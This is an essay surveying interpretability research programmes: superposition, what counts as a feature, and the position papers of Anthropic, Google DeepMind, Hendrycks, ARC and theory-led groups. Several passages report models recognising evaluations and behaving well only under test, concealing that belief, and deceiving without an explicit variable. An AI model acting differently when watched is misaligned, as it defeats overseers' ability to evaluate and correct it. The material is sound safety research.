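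It is also harder to tell whether a network computes something than whether it stores it. Hänni and colleagues showed that a layer with suitable random weights lets one approximately read off the AND of every pair of inputs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports a similar result from training, in which a small network learned much the same pattern of output weights for an AND task even with its first layer frozen at random values. Such an untrained layer has a feature for every pair if a feature is any property that one can read from the activations, but it may have none of these features if a feature must be a variable that the network's own algorithm uses.

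Researchers also disagree about whether training produces computation in superposition. Shi and colleagues trace this disagreement through three recent studies that share a senior author. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a 50-neuron network to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which they took as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features in the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

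Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the unmixed target. With squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the other half. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100, using five to seven neurons for each feature and each neuron for 10 to 12 features. This makes sense because four errors of ½ add up to the same total as one error of 1 when squared, but to only a quarter as much when raised to the fourth power. Squared error was enough to produce superposition in the storage experiments, but not in this computational task. Language models are trained on a different measure of error, so we can't infer directly from either result what they do.

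### Where the features come from

In all these models, the experimenter supplies the features, so the models can show how a network might store or combine given features, but not which features a real network has.

Even in a toy model, the features in the data can differ from those in the network. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used pairs of features that were always active together but had independent values. When the features were not very sparse, the network kept only the sum of each pair and discarded the difference. The input has two features per pair by definition, but the hidden layer has only one direction for them. The same equations fit two descriptions of this result. If "feature" means a property of the input, the network has lost information about two features, but if it means a direction in the hidden layer, the network fully represents one feature.

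Applying the theory to real models requires choosing a list of features. In a 2025 study that Shi and colleagues describe, Liu and colleagues argued from a toy model that a network's error should fall in proportion to 1/*m* as its width *m* grows. They found that open language models closely matched this prediction, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 rather than 1. For this comparison, they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and looked only at the model's last step, which turns activations into predictions of the next token. Tokens are a reasonable choice for that step, but few people who hope to find a feature for deception use "feature" to mean a token.

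Measuring polysemanticity also requires deciding what counts as one concept. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard scores to a set of texts designed to separate words from their meanings. Among inputs containing words with several senses, about 57% of the pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word form rather than involving different concepts. Such a neuron might respond to "bank" in both senses. Whether this makes it polysemantic depends on whether the feature is the word or its meaning, which can't be determined from the scores.

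Elhage and colleagues suggested getting a reference list of features by comparing ordinary models with one built without superposition, even if it performs worse. That model's neurons would be much easier to study. But treating them as the true features of an ordinary model assumes that both models learn the same features.

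## Position papers of the experimental research programmes

Elhage and colleagues proposed a way to find the true features of an ordinary model because they expected it to have some. Many people who train sparse autoencoders and run ablations don't expect a model to have true features. The experimental programmes share most of their techniques, so the techniques are little evidence of what the researchers in each programme think a trained model is. Position papers, in which researchers explain what they hope to achieve and why, are better evidence, though researchers write them partly to persuade.

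### Anthropic: a complete list of parts

Anthropic's interpretability team wanted a complete list of a model's features partly in the hope of checking every one for danger, an idea known as enumerative safety. Elhage and colleagues expressed this hope in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and Olah repeated it in the 2023 essay *Interpretability Dreams*.

The result follows only if everything the model does comes from features acting on one another, the list includes all of them, and people can tell what each one does. If features are only a convenient description, even a good description can omit a rare, dangerous behaviour. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are really composed of features. The safety argument depends on the answer, although their experiments didn't.

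The ambition remained in August 2026, when Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, described it as reading a network the way people read a computer program, with an account of each part that holds in every context. They also extend "superposition" from features to the connections between them. Suppose researchers had found every feature correctly. One feature writes to the residual stream along its direction, and a later feature reads along another. Turner and colleagues call the connection between the two features a virtual weight, and it is stronger the more their directions overlap. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.309. A feature that writes along one direction therefore has a connection of 0.309 to anything that reads along the next, even if the model has no use for that connection.

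Turner and colleagues call a useless connection like this an interference weight. They count a weight as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. This definition is easier to test than one based on the difference between a model's actual weights and its "real" ones, which assumes that real ones exist. But they also hope that removing interference would leave "the circuits the model actually hoped to learn", which brings back the idea of a cleaner network behind the one that training produced.

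### What the strong feature hypothesis assumes

In 2024 Lewis Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, tried to state this picture clearly enough for people to argue about it. His essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* uses "atom" for a direction in activation space and reserves "feature" for whatever the atom may stand for.

Smith distinguishes the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis (many features are directions) from the strong form (all of them are), and thinks the evidence for the weak form is good. That evidence doesn't support the strong form, however many examples researchers collect, because a search for directions can find only directions.

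Smith then identifies an assumption that researchers usually leave unstated, that each direction has one simple meaning, which people can understand by examining that direction alone. Smith calls this the monosemanticity assumption. It is independent of the strong linear representation hypothesis, so there are four possibilities:

| | Every variable has a simple meaning | Some variables have no simple meaning |
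|---|---|---|
| **Every variable is a direction** | A complete list of named directions describes the model | Some directions resist naming, such as one that stores a loop counter |
| **Some variables are not directions** | Some nameable variables are missing from the list, such as days of the week stored as a circle | The list has gaps of both kinds |

The strong feature hypothesis is the top left-hand case, and it is the one that a safety check by complete list requires.

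A loop counter is a variable that tracks how many times a program has repeated a step. It might equal 3 while the program processes a poem, and again while it processes a tax form. Its role is simple and precise, but the texts on which it equals 3 have nothing in common. A feature for "third item in a list" is different, because that is a property of the text. Smith saw no reason why transformers should lack such variables, unless they can perform only shallow computations in a single pass.

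Researchers often score a dictionary by the share of its entries that people can explain from the texts that activate them. A loop counter would fail by this measure, although someone reverse engineering a program would want to find it. The score makes sense only if the monosemanticity assumption is roughly true, so researchers can depend on the assumption in practice even if they would reject it when asked.

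Smith also doubted that a direction keeps the same meaning everywhere. In small Pythia models, some dictionary entries seemed to encode whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses, the construction that Marks and colleagues had studied. But the texts that most strongly activated those entries suggested a more specific meaning. Smith adapted a remark of Wittgenstein's to conclude that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which may differ from one circuit to another.

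### Knowledge without a variable

Even a complete and correctly named list of directions could miss something that a model knows. Smith takes this point from *Styles of Mental Representation*, an essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett argues against the assumption that a system which knows something must contain a part that represents it. Suppose we explain a player's legal knight move by saying that the player looked up the rule. Something must then apply that rule. If applying a rule always took another rule, the explanation would never end, so at some level the system must behave correctly without any part that states how. Dennett calls this knowledge tacit.

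Smith's clearest example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In a much simplified version, the program can play move A or move B. After A, the opponent's two replies lead to positions worth 3 and 5 to the program. After B, they lead to positions worth 9 and 1. The opponent will choose the lower number, so A is worth 3, B is worth 1, and the program plays A. A person would explain that B walks into a trap, but the program has variables only for the values of positions and none for "trap". If the search is 200 moves deep, the choice itself has to appear somewhere in the program, but there may be no place where anyone could read off the reason for it.

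A model might mislead people in this way, by picking whichever answers lead to some result, without having a variable that represents deception. Smith would have been surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, and used AlphaZero only to prove that such cases are possible. Bacteria are a less artificial example. Many separate behaviours make them good at spreading their genes, but no part of a bacterium represents that goal.

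*Zoom In* treats features as the basic objects and circuits as the connections between them. Smith suggests that circuits may be the basic objects instead, and features a by-product that their computation sometimes leaves. If so, saying that a network recognises Arabic with an Arabic feature explains little. The feature might depend only on the alphabet or also on grammar, and finding out which requires examining the circuit that produces it.

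Features are still worth looking for, because finding an explicit representation of something dangerous is useful even if not everything in the model is explicit. Smith's argument undermines only the inference from an unsuccessful search to a safe model. It shows that a model could be unsafe even when the search finds nothing, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

### Replies to Smith

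Smith's readers mostly agreed with the conclusion but argued about whether anyone could test the hypothesis. One commenter pointed out that existing techniques can't distinguish a network that isn't made of directions from one whose directions people can't interpret. Smith answered that finding a structure that has a clear function but doesn't break down into single directions would count against the strong form of the hypothesis, and cited a 2024 paper by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle takes up two dimensions, but Olah had already proposed a sense of "linear representation" broader than a single direction, and a defender could try to fit the circle into that. Smith described rescuing the hypothesis with a vaguer definition of "feature" as a common move.

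Another commenter asked whether multilayer perceptrons were already an obvious counterexample, since they are nonlinear by design. Smith agreed that this was the most natural reading. The toy models had led people to see multilayer perceptrons as approximately manipulating directions and treat everything else in them as noise.

One reader offered a reason to expect a network to represent a property as a direction when it has to make a yes-or-no decision about that property. The decision requires a boundary between the two answers, and if the boundary is flat, the decision depends only on the direction at right angles to it. This argument gives no reason to expect a single direction where the network makes no such decision. Smith thought that only experiments could settle the matter. A commenter who had tested steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour,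 reported that it worked poorly for many concepts. This is only weak evidence that the model does not represent those concepts as directions, since steering with a badly chosen direction would also work poorly.

Smith later conceded that the evidence for the weak form shows only that researchers can often find clear examples of features represented as directions, not that networks represent *many* of their features this way. But Smith became more confident in rejecting the strong feature hypothesis. If it were true, wide enough autoencoders should converge on the same true set of directions, and Smith knew of no evidence that they do, even in toy models.

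In a retrospective review of the essay, Smith added that an endless regress had probably always been fatal to the monosemantic version. The regress is that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature, we must then explain how the feature understands it. This objection seems too quick, because a defender can reply that features don't understand anything, and that a feature's meaning comes from what activates it and what it affects. But a defender who says this must give up the claim that one can understand a feature by looking at it alone. The reply also fits Anthropic's later attribution graphs better than its dictionaries of 2023 and 2024, because the graphs show what each feature affects.

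### Google DeepMind: judging a concept by its use

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Smith's team at Google DeepMind, drops complete reverse engineering as the team's goal and calls it one bet among several. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of very advanced AI, then chooses a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress on the problem. Researchers try the simplest methods first.

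The main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. Lindsey's team at Anthropic took a pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user, and subtracted the difference between their activations while the model ran:

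*h*′ = *h* − *α*(*h*_test − *h*_real)

where *α* sets the strength of the change. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. According to Google DeepMind, directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than this one, which cost a single pair of prompts.

The researchers could subtract the direction without a theory of features and without knowing whether it is a variable in the model's own algorithm. The direction may well be a mixture, since it contains every difference between the two prompts, including tone and wording. Google DeepMind accepts that the researchers' understanding was highly incomplete. It also warns that the hard part of such work is checking that a change in behaviour comes from the model's belief about being tested and not from a side effect of the intervention. That check depends on what the direction represents, so the pragmatic approach reduces the old problem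 of interpretation but does not remove it.

The team first took up sparse autoencoders hoping to represent any activation in an interpretable way. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately they rebuild activations with a given number of active entries, but later concluded that it could not tell what a better score meant. A perfect score would have been informative but seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was too much. The team learned more from tests on practical tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting concepts that nobody thought to look for, but work less well than simpler tools for finding or changing a known concept.

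This position is compatible with any view of what a model is. Google DeepMind still uses "superposition" to name a real obstacle, and lists superposition across several layers among the reasons full reverse engineering is a long way off. It claims that waiting for a complete set of features is a poor use of most researchers' time, not that models lack such a set. The remark "Semantics are unimportant here" is about whether the new work still deserves the name "mechanistic interpretability", not about vocabulary in general.

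The change also drew criticism. In the comments on *a pragmatic vision for interpretability*, one reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what use their theories would be, and that asking for results within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. A third quoted Kuhn's view that a paradigm gains its status by solving a few problems that practitioners regard as acute. In 2020 Olah and colleagues had complained that interpretability had no agreed way to judge results, and proxy tasks could supply one. Proxy tasks would be a narrower standard than Kuhn's examples, because success on a task need not favour one account of models over another.

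### Hendrycks: study the whole before the parts

Another comment, evidently by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the outcome at Google DeepMind entirely foreseeable. Hendrycks had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems because he doubted the mechanistic approach. Such doubts were common, and Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people in the field were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Unlike most sceptics, Hendrycks had a rival programme to offer.

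*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, 2025) treats a trained model as a complex system, in which the important patterns appear at the level of the whole and may not reduce to a short account of the parts. A large model can take up a terabyte, and there may be no explanation of it that is both faithful and small enough for a person to grasp. On this view, a complete list of features would be the wrong goal even if someone could produce it, much as a list of every air molecule's position would be little use to a weather forecaster.

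The alternative is representation engineering, which Andy Zou, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2023. They start with a high-level concept such as honesty, give the model contrasting prompts, record the activations of whole layers, and look for the direction that best captures the contrast. They can monitor the model by measuring its activations along this direction, or change its behaviour by adding the direction to its activations. They compare their approach to the branch of neuroscience that studies patterns across populations of neurons instead of tracing connections between cells.

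Hendrycks rejects circuits as the place to start, but his method still depends on directions, so it assumes something like the weak linear representation hypothesis. It doesn't need the strong form, because the researcher supplies the concept, and the direction could combine a thousand dictionary entries or correspond to nothing an autoencoder would find. Because the method finds only the concepts that someone thought to test, it can't support a claim that a model contains nothing dangerous.

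Lindsey's team used almost the same procedure on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A sceptic of mechanistic interpretability recommended it, members of the best-known mechanistic team carried it out, and another mechanistic team took it as a model for future work.

### Back to neurons

Some experimental researchers have responded to the trouble with dictionaries by returning to the neuron, the unit that *Zoom In* started with. Cammarata's 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In* and helped find its car circuit, in which a clear car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks the team misread it. If the network had been storing the car feature in those neurons, something in a later layer should recover it, and Cammarata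 reports that nothing does. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit like it.

The alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which what a neuron detects broadens during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but its training history connects these cases, which makes it closer to what linguists mean by polysemy than the neuron that responds to cats and cars.

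Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced for unrelated reasons, without changing its size or training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started had rated about 1.7% of neurons in a language model interpretable. Cammarata notes that the newer figures depend heavily on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the rater considers. These choices may explain much of the gap, but it is probably too large for them to explain all of it.

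The conclusion about superposition is harder to accept if superposition means having more features than dimensions, as it does here. A multilayer perceptron usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and each neuron writes to the stream along its own fixed direction. If most of those neurons have distinct functions, the stream receives more distinct features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Clean neurons would therefore be evidence *for* superposition in the residual stream. Cammarata's findings count against the narrower claim that networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons to save space.

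Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reach a similar view by examining neurons' outputs. They treat each neuron as a ready-made steering vector that switches on in certain contexts, and report that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. Neurons could still be polysemantic in the usual sense, which concerns what a neuron responds to, because a neuron could add a single concept in response to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, three months after Turner and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had named polysemantic neurons as one of two main obstacles to reading a network's weights.

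### Anthropic in 2026: from parts to text

For years, the main aim of Anthropic's team was to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. In December 2026 it too announced a change in priorities, giving more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and partial answers had become more urgent. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. Models had also taken part in real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems, and investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

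One of the tools that made the change attractive is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from two copies of the model under study. It works in three steps:

1. One copy receives a list of activations, *h*, and writes a description of it in ordinary language.
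2. The other copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations, producing *ĥ*.
3. Training rewards the pair when *ĥ* is close to *h*.

This method's intermediate form is already text, whereas researchers have to name the entries of a sparse autoencoder after training it. The method assumes that words can convey most of what matters in activations. It uses no dictionary and doesn't assume that activations are sums of components.

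The training requires only that the second copy can use the text, not that the text is true or even understandable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked important cases by other methods. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. A loop counter would be a hard case for this tool too. The text might describe it, leave it out, or encode it in wording that only the second copy understands.

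The team's vocabulary is changing with its tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads out the "concepts" a model represents at its intermediate layers. The lens averages many measurements of how small changes in a layer's activations would affect later activations, producing one linear map per layer. The method relies on the weak linear hypothesis, because a linear map can only recover what is stored roughly linearly. But it doesn't need a list of features, and a concept here is something the lens can express in the model's token vocabulary.

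Lindsey writes that Anthropic already bases some monitoring of deployed models on text-producing tools, but that these tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Elhage and colleagues had imagined a far larger role for a complete list of features. Lindsey's position is also close to Google DeepMind's, and the team's new interest in describing models at several levels of abstraction is close to what Hendrycks had recommended. These changes don't show that the team has stopped believing in features, because Lindsey's reasons concern how hard a full account is and how soon safety work needs results. Someone who was certain that models are made of features could accept all of them.

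### Four questions about one direction

All of these programmes have a use for the direction that Lindsey's team subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is a convenient test of how much they share.

The research programmes describe a direction in a model's activations differently. Anthropic's circuits papers favour a definition under which it is a feature only if the model's own algorithm uses it as a unit. Hendrycks and colleagues would call it a representation of a high-level concept, which is a claim about the whole layer. Google DeepMind calls it a steering vector, a term that requires no further claim about it. Cammarata would want to know which neurons write it.

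The research programmes would mostly pick out the same cases if they began with a named concept, since subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another gives everyone the same direction. They would differ if asked to divide up a whole model. One programme would produce millions of dictionary entries, another would produce a catalogue of neurons, and Hendrycks would decline. They also disagree about which neurons are polysemantic.

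The programmes agree on what a successful search means for safety. If subtracting a direction makes hidden misbehaviour appear, every programme will conclude that the earlier tests were misleading. They used to disagree about failed searches, because only someone who accepted the strong feature hypothesis could treat a complete list of features with no entry for deception as a guarantee that a model was not deceptive. That disagreement has shrunk since 2024, mainly because Anthropic's team no longer puts this guarantee at the centre of its plans.

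Their assumptions about what a model is have changed much less. In the summer of 2026, Turner and colleagues were still looking for a program underlying the weights, while Hendrycks and Hiscott thought there might be no such program small enough to read. Google DeepMind had arranged its work so that it would not have to choose between these views.

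## Position papers of the theory-led research programmes

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, suspects, as Hendrycks and Hiscott do, that a faithful account of a large model would be too big for a person to grasp. ARC still looks for such an account but does not require that a person be able to understand it. Like the other theory-led programmes, it starts from a claim about what a trained network is. Most of these programmes have their own central terms, and few need the word "feature", though several have kept "circuit".

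### Explanations for an algorithm to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, including on inputs nobody has tried. Sampling, which means running the model on random inputs, works badly if catastrophes are rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of an output that counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If each holds on one input in a million, and the structure of the network shows that they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

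A person can follow that explanation, but ARC expects most explanations to be far more complicated, perhaps as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. They would be written in a formal language, and an algorithm would use them to produce the estimate. There would then be much less reason to worry about polysemanticity, because whether two things are "unrelated" depends on what makes sense to people.

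ARC also uses "mechanistic" in its own way. It has not defined the term formally, but it calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows by deduction from the network's structure. Suppose a rough argument from a network's structure suggests that its average output over all 2ⁿ possible inputs is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. A mechanistic estimator should then report an average of 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the argument implies that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones. Ordinary sampling would give 1. By this standard, much of mechanistic interpretability isn't mechanistic, because ablating an attention head on a thousand prompts and averaging the results is sampling.

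The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a kind of explanation that is weaker than a proof. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) illustrates the difference with an example from *Zoom In*, the weights between an early curve detector and a later one. A proof about the later neuron would have to rule out interference from every other neuron, such as an "anti-early curve detector" that cancels the first. A heuristic explanation assumes there is no such neuron until somebody points one out. Similarly, one can treat the digits of π as random and estimate that a tenth of them are zeros.

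To compare explanations, ARC adds up two kinds of surprise, both measured in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight on-or-off inputs. It looks random, but its output is always TRUE. There are 256 possible combinations of inputs, and each could have given TRUE or FALSE, so without an explanation the surprise of this result is 256 bits.

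| What the explanation points out | Explanation | Remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR, which gives TRUE on ¾ of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The final explanation is complete because it shows that one half of the diagram is the negation of the other, and a statement or its negation is always true.

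In principle, this method could settle how to describe the network that told eggs from cubes without anyone having to decide what a feature is. The network's behaviour could be explained in terms of two variables, four kinds of object or twenty images, and the best explanation is the one with the lowest total. A lookup table is the best explanation only if nothing shorter accounts for the behaviour.

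ARC uses "circuit" for both the diagram of gates and the weights between the curve detectors. An explanation of the diagram can be complete because the diagram is a whole system. ARC needs its default assumption for the weights because they are a small part of a network and other parts may interfere with them.

ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation at most about as long as the network itself. Using this explanation, a mechanistic algorithm would estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling could in the same time. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, the full conjecture requires estimates for many randomly chosen questions. A summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, suggests that the conjecture could supply a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. The evidence comes from simple cases. *Estimating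 the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that succeeds on wide multilayer perceptrons with random weights, which contain nothing learned to explain.

Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, returned as its executive director in 2026. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) proposes explaining why a model behaves well in training, using the explanation to predict how the model will behave elsewhere, and then training against any bad behaviour it predicts. For instance, an explanation might show that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. The plan requires every computational phenomenon to have a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. Finding that explanation must also be not much harder than producing the phenomenon by training, which Christiano thinks less likely than not. Christiano treats a trained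 model as a computation like those that mathematicians and physicists already explain, but far more complex.

Christiano considers ambitious mechanistic interpretability "quite similar to ARC's agenda". In an earlier essay, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tentatively expected that the likely forms of mechanistic interpretability would be enough for its plans, and that whatever blocked one approach would probably block the other. ARC and the researchers who hoped to list every feature therefore agree on what a full account of a model would be good for, even though they share hardly any technical vocabulary, and sharing it would not have guaranteed that agreement.

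### What a good predictor must keep track of

Language models are trained to predict text, and computational mechanics specifies precisely what information any good predictor needs, whatever it is made of. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory as a combination of statistical physics and theoretical computer science for studying patterns in time series. The theory puts two histories in the same state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. A predictor can discard which of the two occurred without losing accuracy, but if it merges histories from different states, some of its predictions will be worse.

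Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues apply this theory to transformers. Their central concept is the belief state. When a process with hidden states generates a text, the belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states, given the text so far.

Suppose a process emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats this cycle for ever. An observer starts watching at an unknown point and sees a 1. That digit is twice as likely to come from the step that always emits 1 as from the random step. The next step is therefore the random one with probability ⅔, and the one that always emits 0 with probability ⅓. Continuing in this way gives:

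| Digits seen | Next step emits 0 | Next step emits 1 | Next step is random | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ½ |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| 1, 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

After 1, 0 and after 1, 1, 0, 1, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a researcher who examined only the next prediction would see no difference. But the belief state distinguishes the two sequences, because the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the longer one and has only a one in four chance of being 0 in the shorter one.

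The three probabilities always add up to 1, so a belief about this process is a point in a two-dimensional triangle. Shai and colleagues report finding such points in the residual stream of small transformers, arranged as the theory predicts. They can describe this without the word "feature". Someone who uses that word for a variable in the network's own algorithm would probably count the whole belief as one feature with two dimensions. A single dictionary entry could cover only part of the belief, and people would have trouble naming such entries from the text, because "probably at the random step", like Smith's loop counter, has little to do with the text's subject.

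Computational mechanics assumes that a trained model is a nearly ideal predictor of a process with hidden states. Experimenters can choose the process for a small model, but nobody knows the hidden process behind English. The theory also determines only which histories a model must distinguish. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model uses directions to do this and whether any neuron becomes polysemantic.

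### Concepts that survive translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) address a related question in *Natural Latents*. Suppose two predictors, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions but use different internal variables, and Bob may be an AI. The paper's theorem gives conditions under which Alice can be sure that one of her variables has a counterpart in Bob's model.

A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent Λ natural over the observations *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ if it meets two conditions:

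- Mediation: once Λ is known, the observations are independent of one another. In symbols, P(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × … × P(*X*ₙ | Λ).
- Redundancy: leaving out any one observation loses no information about Λ. In symbols, P(Λ | all the observations) = P(Λ | all except *X*ⱼ), for every *j*.

The first three examples below adapt theirs:

| Latent | Observations | Mediation | Redundancy |
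|---|---|---|---|
| The bias of a die | A handful of rolls | Yes | No, since every roll adds information |
| The colour of a bicycle | The pixels of a photograph | No, since the pixels also share a shape | Yes |
| The temperature of a gas at equilibrium | Widely separated parts of the gas | Yes | Yes |
| The language of a document | Its paragraphs | No, since they also share a topic | Yes |

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observations, and that each uses latents that mediate between them. It says that Alice can then guarantee a translation, whatever latents Bob has chosen, if and only if her latent is natural. (There is also a technical condition about random noise, which Alice can always arrange to meet.)

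In the simplest case, there are two observations. Alice can work out her latent from either one alone, so it is part of what they have in common. Bob's latent mediates, so it captures everything the two observations have in common, including Alice's latent. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use all the observations except the last as his latent. This passes the test for mediation, because only one observation is left to explain. Alice's latent can then be translated into Bob's terms only if she can work it out without the last observation, and the same argument applies to each of the others.

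In practice the conditions usually hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two people who each flip the same biased coin 1,000 times and note whether heads or tails came up more often (the median result). If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, both will almost certainly note heads, so either person's flips are enough to know the result. If it lands heads 51% of the time, each gets a majority of heads only about three times in four, and they will often disagree.

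Wentworth and Lorell write about latents and concepts rather than features, circuits, superposition and polysemanticity. Some interpretability researchers also use the word "latent", but they mean a dictionary entry. A natural latent belongs to a probabilistic model, and the theorem doesn't place it in any layer or direction. A dictionary entry that tracks Arabic text is therefore a latent in the interpretability sense, but not a natural latent. Under the theory, any latent that mediates between the paragraphs of a document has to contain the document's language, possibly mixed with much else, because the language is redundant across the paragraphs.

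The theorem treats a model as a Bayesian agent, which updates its probabilities in the ideal way. The natural abstraction hypothesis adds the empirical claim that the world contains many natural latents and that very different learners settle on them. Wentworth and Lorell offer two pieces of evidence that concepts converge: babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have nearly the right concepts, and researchers can graft parts of one neural network onto another. A critic can accept the theorem and reply that today's models may agree because they all learn from human writing and photographs. The theorem's guarantee also covers only the observations on which Alice and Bob make the same predictions. It would therefore only partly cover an AI that predicts much better than people, which is the case where people would most want a translation.

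### Structure in the weights

Belief states and natural latents describe the information a model holds, while two other programmes start with its weights. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues at the research organisation Timaeus use singular learning theory, which studies models whose weights are partly redundant.

A network with two weights, *a* and *b*, might multiply its input by *ab*. If the right multiplier is 1, its loss (the error that training reduces) might be (*ab* − 1)². Doubling *a* and halving *b* changes nothing, so there is a curve of perfect settings and only one direction in which the error grows. The network therefore behaves as if it had one weight. Singular learning theory measures this by how quickly the volume of acceptable settings shrinks as the permitted loss, ε, gets smaller. The volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient.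 In this example λ is ½, whereas it would be 1 if each weight had to be exactly right on its own. Researchers who use the theory take a change in λ during training as a sign that structure is forming or changing.

To connect this geometry with particular parts of a trained network, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrow a definition from the physics of materials: internal structure is whatever causes the patterns in a system's responses to outside disturbances. The disturbance here is a slight change in the data, such as a larger share of computer code. The part of the network can be any subset of the weights, though in practice they use attention heads. They sample many small changes to the weights, favouring those that do little harm, and calculate a "susceptibility" for each head *C* and each token *y* that follows a text *x*:

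χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − *L*)

In this formula, φ is the rise in the overall loss *L* when only the weights of *C* change, and ℓ is the loss on the token *y*. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise and fall together.

As a simplified example, suppose three changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0, 1 and 2. If they raise the loss on some token by 0, 3 and 6, then χ is −4/3. The changes harm this prediction disproportionately, which suggests that the head helps to make it. Baker and colleagues call this expression. If the changes instead lower the loss on the token by 0, 1 and 2, then χ is +4/3, and the head seems to work against the prediction, which they call suppression.

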